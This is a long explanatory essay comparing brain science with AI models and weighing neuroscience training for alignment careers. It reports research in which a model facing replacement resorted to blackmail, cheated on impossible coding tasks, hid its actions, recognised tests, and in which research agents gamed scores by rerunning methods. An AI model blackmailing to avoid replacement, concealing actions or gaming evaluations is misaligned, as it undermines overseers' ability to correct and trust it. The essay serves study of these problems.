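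Neurons in both brains and AI models respond to more than one thing. Quian Quiroga's team found a cell that seemed to respond only to Jennifer Aniston, but it later also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

The likeness suggests that a system that has to connect how things look with their names will tend to form units that respond to a thing regardless of its appearance. CLIP's training favored such units because it rewarded linking very different pictures to the same word. Interpretability researchers can reasonably look for similar units in other models trained on pictures and text.

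The likeness doesn't show that CLIP recognises things as people do. When the OpenAI team stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP went from identifying it correctly to identifying it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. A person would read the label and still see an apple. CLIP made the mistake because its neurons respond to a thing's written name as well as to the thing itself, which is the same property that makes them resemble neurons in the brain.

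The neurons also do different jobs. Concept cells are in and around the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. Some start responding to a new picture after the patient has seen it paired with a familiar one only a few times. But CLIP's connections don't change while it is in use. A neurologist therefore can't use what they know about hippocampal damage in patients to predict what ablating a multimodal neuron will do to CLIP.

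### Emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for counterparts of human emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model to write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text, which left one direction in the model's activation space for each emotion, such as desperation or calm.

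The directions were arranged much as psychologists would expect. Their main axis of variation correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is ($r$ = 0.81), and the second correlated with ratings of how intense it is ($r$ = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised, since the model had learned from human-written text.

Editing the activations showed that the directions affect behaviour. One test used a version of the blackmail scenario that Gurnee and colleagues also used, in which a company is about to replace its assistant. The researchers added or subtracted a direction at 5% of the activations' usual size.

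| Change | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More desperation | 72% |
| Less calm | 66% |
| Less desperation, or more calm | 0% |

The researchers used an early version of the model for this because the final version recognised the test too often. In another test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. It cheated in about 5% of runs when they strongly suppressed desperation and in about 70% when they strongly increased it.

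The evidence is against the model having moods, though a neuroscientist might conclude that it does. Its emotion directions follow whatever passage it is processing. When an excited user sends a frantic message, the "calm" direction stays inactive, then becomes active as the model writes a measured reply. In people, by contrast, bad news can affect how they respond to everything else for hours.

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state in the model. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters felt one of 15 emotions, sometimes without showing it. The classifier identified the emotion correctly in 39% to 83% of new dialogues of the same kinds, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. The model might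 still store an emotion in a form the classifier couldn't detect. But it may not need to store one, because attention lets it use earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes what stronger evidence would look like. Experimenters have found a pattern of activity in the hypothalamus that builds up and persists when they stimulate certain cells, while other disturbances soon die away. Nobody has shown that language models have an equivalent.

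The likeness therefore supports short-range predictions. Developers can expect a model to behave more recklessly while its desperation direction is active, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring for this. But developers can't assume that a model calmed at the start of a long task will stay calm, as a person might, or that it feels anything. Calm isn't always good either, since the same edit that prevented blackmail made the model more likely to flatter users and give in to them.

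The directions may not represent emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that they track situations, such as running out of options, that people happen to describe in emotional terms. She points out that increasing desperation made the model cheat with no sign of distress in its writing, whereas reducing calm made it cheat with visible agitation. This difference isn't decisive, because desperate people can also stay composed. She also cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which positive emotions made destructive actions more likely and negative ones made them less likely.

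Anthropic's report uses sparse autoencoder features to analyse cases in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing, but gives no emotion readings for them. Peiris suggests taking those readings, which Anthropic could easily do. If they stay flat while features for concealment are active, a monitor that relies on emotion readings would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

### Evolution and contraception

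A well-known argument in AI safety compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it produced people who enjoy sex. Once people invented contraception, they could enjoy sex without having children. The argument is that developers may similarly train an AI system for one goal and get a system that pursues another. The difference may become obvious only when the system is capable enough to find new options.

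Quintin Pope, who argued alongside Turner that childhood is the better guide to how values form, has explained in most detail why evolution is a poor comparison. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) addresses the related claim that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, he writes, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection then changes the species only slightly. Human abilities took off when culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI training has no such bottleneck, because each step builds directly on what the network has already learned. In a later comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he explained that he also objects to attempts to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

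His account also bears on contraception. Selection acts on genes, which set up the brain's initial wiring and innate rewards, but it can't adjust the synapses behind a particular decision. Gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime, because it does adjust the weights behind a particular output. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the designer who chooses the network's structure and reward function.

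Hesse's test helps here. At least three things caused people to depart from what selection favoured, and they apply to AI to different degrees:

- Selection couldn't correct behaviour directly. Developers can, at least for behaviour they notice.
- Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have aimed at it. A language model has read about what its developers want.
- Contraception arrived too recently for selection to have had much effect. AI systems will also meet situations that never came up in training, and a capable system could act before anyone retrains it.

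The third cause also applies well to AI, so the analogy still partly holds. Its defenders can add that some AI systems now work through long problems in steps or keep notes between tasks. These systems can therefore learn things without a weight update, which makes training a little more like evolution than it used to be.

The lifetime comparison doesn't remove the worry either. If people come to value things other than the rewards that trained them, as Turner and Pope argue, then the reward doesn't determine what a learner will want. Both comparisons show that optimising for one thing can produce an agent that pursues another, but not how likely this is in an AI system or how far its goals would depart from the intended ones.

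### How much computing a brain needs

Forecasters have also used the brain to estimate when AI might match people. A rough calculation starts with the brain's $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signal per second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate each signal, the brain does the equivalent of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, mostly because nobody knows how much of a synapse's chemistry matters.

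At $10^{15}$ operations per second, a person uses about $10^{24}$ operations in the first thirty years of life (about $10^9$ seconds). Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about $10^{23}$, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$. By these estimates, GPT-4 used more computation than a person does in growing up, but it did not acquire all of an adult's abilities. Equal computation gives equal ability only if the two systems learn equally efficiently, which is unlikely because their learning rules and data differ.

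Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as *Bio Anchors*, was more careful. She averaged several biological estimates of the computation AGI would need, including ones based on a human lifetime, a brain-sized network trained on short or long tasks, and all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. She then projected when developers could afford that much, which gave a central date for AGI in the 2050s.

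Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews how the forecast has held up. Cotra correctly expected computing to drive progress and came close on how much companies would spend. Her main mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She estimated about 30% a year, based largely on a study of how quickly researchers had reduced the computing needed to match an old image classifier. The figure for leading AI models was about 200%. Together with the growth in computing, this meant effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

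If the requirement is $G$ times what is available today and effective computing grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log G}{\log g}$$

Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, so $G = 10^{12}$. Closing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the brain's requirement changes the answer by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster. The forecast was wrong mainly because of a fact about machine learning, and better neuroscience wouldn't have prevented the error.

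With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives a date of around 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but that doesn't show the date is right. The biological figures may not be necessary. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model but replaced them with his own estimate of how much computing AGI requires.

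The brain shows that a physical system can have human-level intelligence while running on about 20 watts. This is good evidence that such intelligence doesn't require impossible amounts of hardware. But forecasters can't infer from it how much computing a differently built system will need to learn the same things, or what that system will do once it has learned them.

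## What a neuroscience training is worth in alignment work

Someone can know a great deal about the brain and very little about how an AI model works, so people who give career advice disagree about whether anyone should train in neuroscience to work on alignment. Most of the argument has taken place on internet forums, where participants rely on experience and guesswork because there is little data.

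### The argument from 2017 to 2022

Sotala made his 2017 appeal because guides for newcomers recommended mathematics and computer science and hardly mentioned the mind. He agreed that everyone in the field needs a basic grasp of both subjects, but he wanted some people to major, or at least minor, in psychology or cognitive science. He suggested four problems for them: how to persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously, how quickly an AI might become an expert, what human values are, and how a mind can use several models of the world at once. The last problem arises, for example, when an AI built to make diamonds learns that they consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and must still recognise them. Psychologists might find out how people cope with this sort of change. Neuroscience had a small part in his plans, mostly as a source of ideas about motivation.

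Linsefors had a more personal reason for asking psychologists to join. She had many questions about what preferences are and where they come from, and she didn't know whether another community had already answered them. A safety team can find that out by talking to someone who knows the literature, without anyone changing career. But she also wanted original research on what makes people, parts of the brain and organisations friendly, and she thought psychologists should choose their own questions.

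The commenter who suspected it was wise to neglect psychology told Sotala that only mathematics, pure or applied, reliably teaches people to think precisely enough, so anyone who wanted to contribute through psychology should master mathematics first. The commenter also feared that people without that grounding would find the psychological approach appealing and overrate what they could do with it. A student of cognitive science later objected that mathematics, AI and computer science made up more than 60% of their own studies, mostly in courses shared with students of those subjects. If that is common, a degree's name is a poor guide to whether its holder can do technical work.

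The 2022 guide for "brain enthusiasts" gave students two sets of advice, depending on what AI safety turns out to need. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is mostly technical and nobody builds brain-like AI, so students need solid programming and at least rudimentary mathematics, and their knowledge of the brain is only occasionally useful. In the optimistic scenario, the field lacks brain scientists only because of who happened to found it, and easy projects are available to them. Students should then learn basic coding and the technical vocabulary without spending too long on either. In both scenarios they need some programming and have to explain why the brain is relevant. The main difference is how much time they should spend on retraining.

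Researchers have done some of the easy projects since then. Anthropic's researchers have looked for a global workspace and for emotion concepts in Claude. Outsiders can still study open models, which are much better than the ones available in 2022.

### A tenfold difference

In 2022 a student of philosophy, neuroscience and cognition in Germany asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether to switch to a more technical degree. One commenter estimated that a degree in AI would be about ten times as valuable for technical alignment research, if the student was equally suited to both. The commenter said that the number was made up, and didn't extend the claim to AI governance. The commenter argued that many people from philosophy, neuroscience and cognitive science already wanted to help and had trouble finding anything useful to do, while there were many more openings for people who knew AI.

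This argument is more about the job market than the brain. The value of a degree is roughly the chance that it leads to useful work multiplied by how useful that work is. If AI graduates were five times as likely as neuroscience graduates to find such work, and each did twice as much good in it, an AI degree would be worth ten times as much. The reply includes a reason to think AI graduates are much more likely to find such work, but almost nothing about how much good they do in it. Their advantage in finding work can also change within a few years, as companies hire different people or more graduates compete for the same posts.

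A commenter in a similar discussion drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that another neuroscientist might add more than another computer scientist because plenty of computer scientists already work on AI safety and very few neuroscientists do. That would be right if the few neuroscientists who try to enter the field easily found valuable work, but the reports from people who have tried are discouraging. Someone who had spoken to about a dozen neuroscientists in the effective altruism movement, none of whom specialised in machine learning, was pessimistic afterwards about what their research could do for alignment.

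*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* advertised jobs that combined experiments on people with machine learning. A computational cognitive scientist who fitted the description, and who had spent about five years looking for a way into AI safety, later estimated that such jobs came up at most twice a year. One applicant for a similar job at DeepMind reported that the early stages of hiring tested neural networks, coding and algorithms, and included no questions about research on human subjects.

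Critics of this estimate replied that vacancies reflect what organisations can currently fund and manage, which may be less than the problem needs. This objection is fair when considering how a foundation should spend money over ten years, but it is less helpful to a graduate who needs a salary next year.

### What safety teams want

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, calls for a quantitative background, though not necessarily in computer science or machine learning. It describes exceptionally talented people who moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year. The organisation's earlier review was more encouraging to neuroscientists. It said people could enter from neuroscience, especially computational neuroscience, and that those who already had such a background might not have to return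 to study.

The current guide's advice on judging one's own fit doesn't mention neuroscience, though this may not reflect a lower opinion of it. According to the earlier review, most researchers would begin with a doctorate in machine learning, so it made sense to name an exception. The current guide puts more weight on tests that anyone can take. For example, DeepMind's safety team once said it would probably interview people for engineering posts if they shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in it.

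Staff at MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, asked employers more systematically. In the winter and spring of 2024 they held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others, and sorted the people teams wanted into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. "Connectors" develop original theories and use them to decide which experiments matter. "Amplifiers" know enough of the science to be useful, but mainly manage people and projects.

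| Employer | Most wanted |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Experienced iterators with strong machine learning |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators with some experience |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then iterators |
| Universities | Iterators, but with more interest in connectors than elsewhere |

The large companies had long backlogs of experiments and wanted people who could get through them. Small organisations usually had a founder with a theory and didn't want a second theory. One interviewee said there were a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

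These answers are bad news for a neuroscientist who arrives with a theory of how the brain could make AI safe, since that person is applying as an inexperienced connector. A neuroscientist who can program and has run hundreds of experiments has more of what the teams wanted, though MATS warned that even good iterators from outside the field may need six months or more to learn it. Someone who has kept a large laboratory project on schedule might do well as an amplifier. When MATS published its findings, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that a manager was then the team's most important vacancy.

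The interviews are a limited guide for anyone choosing now. They are more than two years old, and the interviewees didn't agree about what they would need later. MATS also interviewed only existing organisations, which tend to want help with work they have already chosen. One reader suggested that their answers may therefore understate the need for connectors.

Employers sometimes look well beyond engineering. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2026 that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). This shows that at least one leading company will pay for unusual expertise, but it isn't evidence of demand for neuroscience.

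### Skills that transfer and skills that don't

| Skill | What neuroscientists often have | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | Practice with controls, confounding factors and interventions | Practice in changing a model's training or activations |
| Analysing data | Statistics for many noisy signals recorded at once | Familiarity with how language models are built and trained |
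| Programming | Scripts that analyse their own data | Experience of large shared codebases and of training models on many processors |
| Leading research | A project of their own, taken from question to publication | Knowledge of which safety problems matter and what others have tried |

Experience with noisy data can help in alignment work, even though researchers can record an artificial network's activations without noise. A model's behaviour varies from one run to the next, and anyone who tries many methods and reports the best will overestimate how good it is. Suppose a team tests 150 equally good methods, and random error typically shifts each score by three points. The top scorer will look about eight points better than it is. People who have analysed brain scans should recognise this as the multiple-comparisons problem from the dead salmon study, but so should statisticians and careful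 machine-learning researchers.

The missing skills are easier for some neuroscientists to learn than for others. A computational neuroscientist usually knows the linear algebra and probability already and may have trained neural networks to model recordings, while a cellular neuroscientist may have to start with programming. 80,000 Hours considers advanced mathematics much less important than programming and practical machine learning for most of this work, so the cellular neuroscientist can overcome the main obstacle with practice.

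People from other fields can also learn neuroscience and use it without a degree in the subject. Byrnes, who leads the best-known research agenda based on the brain, trained as a physicist and taught himself neuroscience. He had what he called a vague impression that what people study in neuroscience doctorates overlaps very little with what matters for AI safety. But the mistakes he later corrected in his early posts suggest that an agenda like his benefits from trained neuroscientists, though a few hours of their criticism may help it more than someone doing a new doctorate.

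### A degree not yet begun and a degree already held

The tenfold estimate was advice to a student who could still choose a subject, and who could spend the years and tuition fees of a neuroscience degree on something else. If such a student's only aim is technical alignment work, and both subjects suit them equally, AI is the safer choice. It leads to more of the existing jobs, and a student of AI can learn a good deal of neuroscience later from books and colleagues, as Byrnes did.

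Students can often combine the two fields. The German student was considering a joint degree in AI and cognitive science. A student who much prefers neuroscience can choose the most mathematical programme available and take machine-learning courses alongside it. At doctoral level, one forum adviser recommended neuroscience as a way around the extreme competition for places in computer science. The adviser said neuroscience professors were desperate for people who could code, so a student could join one of their laboratories and spend the whole doctorate on computational work with other people's recordings.

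Cost is another reason for students mainly interested in human values to hesitate about neuroscience. The same adviser said a quick survey of moral decisions costs about $5 per participant, while a brain scanner costs about $500 an hour and produces data that are hard to interpret. To justify the extra cost, brain data would have to reveal something important that people's answers don't, and a psychology professor in the discussion doubted that neuroscience had found many such things.

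A computational neuroscientist who has just finished a doctorate faces a different decision. The years are spent whatever happens next, so the only thing to compare is the value of each possible next step. That person might take a second doctorate, in machine learning, or spend a year retraining and then apply for jobs. Suppose the doctorate takes five years, and the year of retraining leads to work that is 70% as useful per year as the work of someone with the doctorate. After $T$ years in total, the two plans have produced the same amount of useful work when

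$$T - 5 = 0.7\,(T - 1)$$

which gives a $T$ of about 14. Over ten years, retraining produces 6.3 units of work and the doctorate produces 5. The calculation is harsh on the doctorate because, as 80,000 Hours points out, students can do valuable research before they graduate. If each year of the doctorate is worth 30% of a normal year, the plans are level after about nine years. The figures are only illustrative, but under either assumption the second doctorate needs most of a decade to pay off, and it is a bad bet for anyone who expects the important work to happen sooner.

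A neuroscience doctorate also keeps some of its value in alignment work. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave argues that a doctorate isn't the best preparation for most roles, and that people who want to run experiments for others will learn faster as engineers on a good team. But he considers it excellent preparation for people who want to lead their own research direction. A neuroscientist with a doctorate has already had much of this preparation, though not with AI models. They could find out in a few months whether they enjoy interpretability work and are good at it by reproducing a paper on an open model.

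A postdoctoral researcher whose skills are in surgery and recording has the hardest choice. Most of their laboratory expertise has no use at an AI company, and they may be competing with younger people who have programmed for years. They could learn to program, use their experience of running projects in a management job, or consider AI governance, which the tenfold estimate didn't cover.

Their other option is to stay in the laboratory and change what they study. If Byrnes is right that human social instincts are among the most valuable things to understand, someone who can record from a mouse's hypothalamus would waste a rare skill by becoming an average machine-learning engineer. A postdoc who doubts his forecast that advanced AI will be brain-like has much less reason to stay for safety's sake, and staying also depends on finding funding.

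### When AI does the engineering

All this advice assumes that safety teams need people to write code and run experiments. AI systems now do more of both. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents the company built in early 2026 outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a broader set of problems.

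They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information, and found small open models that showed each one. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

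$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 60% honest answers to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Each problem had several tests, and the agents had to improve on all of them without a clear loss of general ability.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research wrote 30 proposals for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130 over that time, not counting the graphics processors. A human researcher at $150 an hour cost up to $1,200.

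The contest was uneven because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities, and a few trial runs might have revealed this. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against an average of 20% for six human proposals, but also that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues, like Anthropic, warn against treating the results as a direct comparison.

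Even so, the study weakens the case for years of retraining as an engineer. The agents did the work of an iterator, the type employers most wanted in 2024. If agents keep improving, a neuroscientist without engineering skills will have less to catch up on, because an agent can write the training code. That improvement will also make it harder to get hired to write that code, and AI graduates will lose part of the advantage behind the tenfold estimate.

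The study also bears on the hope that brain scientists will contribute unusual ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no clear difference, but they came from people who had published on the same failures, so the comparison didn't test ideas from a distant field. The agents' own ideas were often conventional, and on flattery 98% of their methods used one published technique. When the researchers made agents reject ideas that weren't novel enough, the winning method for power-seeking did much better in a separate behavioural test, but the winning method for flattery did worse. Unusual ideas can therefore help, but agents may be able to produce them without people.

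Someone still has to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Cognitive neuroscientists and psychologists learn to measure things they can't observe directly and to tell when a subject has passed a test for the wrong reason. Dehaene and Naccache did this kind of work when they suggested further experiments on Claude's workspace.

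People also have to check the agents' results. Chen and colleagues' monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. An experimentalist should know why that is wrong, but has to understand the code and the training well enough to notice it.

Nobody has tested whether neuroscientists design better tests of AI models than other researchers do, and AI agents are starting to do this work too. In the same study, an AI auditor invented some of the test conversations and an AI judge scored them. A student who starts a degree in 2026 will graduate around 2030 and can't know which tasks will still need a person by then. Statistics, experimental design and enough machine learning to check an agent's work are useful in more of the possible outcomes than brain anatomy or the details of this year's software.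 A student can learn all three in a good department of either subject.

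## Whether neuroscientists move into AI safety

Some neuroscientists move into AI safety, and a few hold prominent posts at Anthropic, but nobody seems to have published a good count. The evidence is one informal table from 2022, some figures from training programmes, surveys about related questions, and the careers of people who made the move.

### Counting safety researchers by degree

The table comes from the 2022 guide for "brain enthusiasts". Its two writers used an existing dataset of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish and discuss their work, to count each person's posts. They then looked up the field of each person's most recent degree. Almost everyone on the list had studied computer science, physics or mathematics. The writers named three people with a different formal education (Abram Demski, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo) and made a separate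 exception for researchers who had since turned to brain-related topics.

This is a rough guide even to the field of 2022. It ranks people by how much they posted on one website, and many researchers at AI companies publish elsewhere. The writers also said that some entries were almost certainly wrong. One researcher with a computer science degree commented that they had worked on cognitive science in a Stanford laboratory, and one of the writers offered to change the entry to computational cognitive science. Classifying people by degree would also be misleading for Byrnes, who would be listed under physics.

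Admissions figures from MATS, the training programme that interviewed employers in 2024, don't show how many participants were neuroscientists, because they give people's level of education but not their subject. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS admitted 63 of 429 applicants. It reported that 28% of those admitted had a doctorate or were studying for one, 30% had reached master's level, 38% had a bachelor's degree or were still in college, and 3% had no college education.

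MATS's ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level. Its example fields were computer science, machine learning, mathematics and physics, which left out neuroscience, but it encouraged people who didn't fit the description to apply anyway. On a programming test that MATS gave to some applicants, 40% of the people it accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Just over half of the final presentations involved interpretability, the area closest to neuroscience, but MATS planned to reduce that share in later rounds.

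MATS also surveyed people who had finished its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied in 2024, 78% were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. MATS again reported their level of education. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to do so.

The 2022 guide recommended another programme, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), which deliberately seeks researchers from fields such as neuroscience. Even a complete list of its fellows and their degrees would therefore be weak evidence of how common neuroscientists are in AI safety as a whole.

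AE Studio, the company that tested self-other overlap, surveyed alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* lists $3,720 in charity donations, at $40 per eligible respondent, which implies about 93 people. AE Studio published the anonymised answers and hoped others would use them to study the community's intellectual make-up. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report safety researchers' academic backgrounds.

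### Where neuroscience doctorates lead

The other way to count is to start with neuroscientists and see where they end up. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience*, Ullrich, Ogawa and Jones-London (2024) analysed the careers of 781 people with neuroscience doctorates who had finished their training. All were US citizens or permanent residents with some link to a grant from the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. The researchers sorted them into four groups: academic research, academic teaching, research outside academia, and science-related work other than research.

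None of these groups is specific to AI. A neuroscientist who had joined an AI company would probably have chosen "research outside academia", along with people at drug companies and government laboratories. Ullrich and colleagues also excluded 85 people who were unemployed or worked outside science, and someone who had become a software engineer might have been among them. Ullrich and colleagues collected the answers in the summer of 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded.

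The study is more useful on why people leave universities. Academia was the "default path" for new doctoral students, and their interest in other careers grew gradually. People who cared most about pay or varied work were less likely to have stayed in academia. Those who left but had a strong interest in research tended to find research jobs elsewhere. An interpretability job offers both research and high pay, so it might appeal to people who would otherwise have stayed.

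A newer survey covers a group much closer to AI. *Trainees’ perspectives and recommendations for catalyzing the next generation of NeuroAI researchers* (Luppi, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 106 students and early-career researchers who worked on both neuroscience and AI. Only 18% said a career in industry was what they most wanted, but 39% expected to work there in five to ten years. Although 39% wanted to combine industry with academia, few expected to manage it.

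These trainees were less prepared for AI jobs than the word "NeuroAI" suggests:

- 32% had no formal training in AI, and another 34% had only some, such as a few university courses.
- 21% felt that a lack of AI credentials or training seriously limited their work.
- 48% had no experience of a relevant industry.

Luppi and colleagues also cite evidence that only about 15% of neuroscience doctoral programmes require students to learn to code, so few people in the wider field are likely to be better prepared than this group, which had chosen to work with AI. The survey covers careers in industry generally and can't show how many respondents wanted to work on safety. About half of them worked in the field mainly to satisfy their own curiosity.

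Neuroscientists' attitudes to industry seem to be changing. Sreekanth Chalasani, who helps run an internship scheme for neuroscience students at the University of California, San Diego, told The Transmitter that many now start a doctorate intending to work for a biotechnology or AI company. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* reports that many neuroscientists expect closer ties with industry, partly because of advances in AI and falling public funding.

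Federal funding cuts in the United States may be pushing people out of neuroscience faster than AI companies are attracting them. Hamilton (2025), in *Young brain researchers ponder other careers amid federal funding cuts*, reported that many young brain scientists were reconsidering their careers. Some of them may move into AI safety, but scientists who lose their grants have many other options.

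### People who made the move

Three researchers at Anthropic have backgrounds in computational or theoretical neuroscience. Jack Lindsey, who did his doctorate at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, leads Anthropic's Model Psych team. In MATS's *Jack Lindsey*, a short profile in his own words, he says the team studies what happens inside language models when they introspect, adopt a persona or represent emotions. The team also uses the techniques from this research to check Anthropic's commercial models for signs of deception or of awareness that they are being tested.

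Deep Ganguli has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from New York University and a first degree in electrical engineering and computer science. Between his doctorate and his work at Anthropic, he set up grant programmes at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and directed research programmes at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Deep Ganguli*. At Anthropic, he works on interpretability and the effects of AI on society.

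Jan Kirchner, one of the two writers of the 2022 guide, studied how synapses are organised in the developing visual cortex. His LessWrong profile, under the name Jan, still describes him as a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at a Max Planck institute in Frankfurt, but according to Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner*, he is now an alignment researcher at Anthropic and earlier contributed to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. His best-known safety work is on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which has no obvious connection with synapses. He had told students that a background like his might be a great strength or only occasionally useful, and his own publications seem to fit the second description better.

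Adam Shai spent more than a decade working towards a professorship in experimental neuroscience before he left to do technical safety research full time. A year later he wrote that the move had been emotionally difficult. He hadn't known whether he could succeed in a new field or support his family, and he had thought of himself as a neuroscientist for most of his adult life. He wished he had gone sooner, as Neel Nanda had suggested. Someone who had left neuroscience in 2015 replied that it had been hard for them too, and that they hoped to go back if the arrival of AGI went well. Shai later co-founded Simplex, a research organisation that studies how neural networks represent the world.

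Nathan Helm-Burger took a slower route into AI safety. According to Foresight Institute's *Nathan Helm-Burger*, he studied neuroscience in graduate school, worked for five years as a data scientist and machine-learning engineer, and then spent four years on alignment and safety. He still uses neuroscience, since one of his topics is what interpretability can learn from it.

Neuroscientists have also found work supporting other people's research. At least four MATS staff members have trained or done research in neuroscience. One earned a doctorate at Johns Hopkins, spent 12 years at Google studying how people use its products, and began independent safety research in 2024. Another, who worked on neuroscience and speech perception, sees strong parallels between mechanistic interpretability and the questions about neural representation she used to study. Most of the four manage research projects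 and coach younger researchers, a role close to what MATS called an amplifier.

Most of these people could already program or do mathematics when they moved. Ganguli had an engineering degree, Helm-Burger had five years of machine learning experience, and the Johns Hopkins graduate had a master's degree in computer science. Their employers may have hired them for those skills and regarded the neuroscience as a bonus. Only Helm-Burger and the speech researcher explicitly connect what they learned about brains to their current work, though people do not usually discuss such connections in short professional profiles.

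### Borderline cases and people who didn't get in

How many neuroscientists have moved into AI safety depends on what counts as neuroscience and what counts as safety. Trenton Bricken works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he is trying to get Claude to detect misalignment automatically. The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken* lists his doctorate as systems biology, but as an undergraduate he designed his own degree in biological and artificial intelligence. A count of neuroscientists in the field could reasonably include or exclude him.

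Ching Fang's case is also unclear, because she uses the same methods as safety researchers but her immediate aim is to learn about science. She organised a workshop at Cosyne in April 2025, began a fellowship at an alignment organisation in June, and by November had a full-time job at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Her work there applies interpretability to AI models built for science.

Jon Garcia has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and has wanted to build artificial minds since he was at school. He works as a data scientist at a medical-device company and studies AI in his spare time. He may be happy there, but a list of neuroscientists who successfully moved into AI safety would omit people like him, because they aren't on any safety team's website.

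People who tried and failed are even harder to find. Somebody who applies for a few jobs, hears nothing and returns to the laboratory has little reason to write about it. One alumnus in the MATS survey had been applying for years to any safety job that suited their circumstances, and was beginning to doubt that they would do much good in one. Another left the programme feeling they had no place in the community. MATS didn't say what either had studied. The clearest case is still the computational cognitive scientist, from a neighbouring field, who spent about five years trying to get into AI safety.

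### Jobs and grants

Anthropic will hire neuroscientists for interpretability, but it doesn't specifically ask for them. It advertises the job of *Research Scientist, Interpretability* at $350,000 to $850,000 a year, describing the work as something like "biology" or "neuroscience" of neural networks and also comparing it to reverse engineering a computer program. Applicants need a strong research record in any field, some previous work on interpretability, and familiarity with Python. Everyone on the team writes code.

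A neuroscientist with good publications could therefore meet the first requirement without having studied AI. To meet the second, they would need to have started interpretability work before applying, perhaps by reproducing a published result in their spare time. In another recruiting message, the team said that most of its members had come from other fields, including neuroscience, physics, mathematics, biology, data visualisation and software engineering, but it gave no numbers. More recently, Anthropic has advertised for engineers to support the team, saying that engineering and infrastructure had become a bottleneck.

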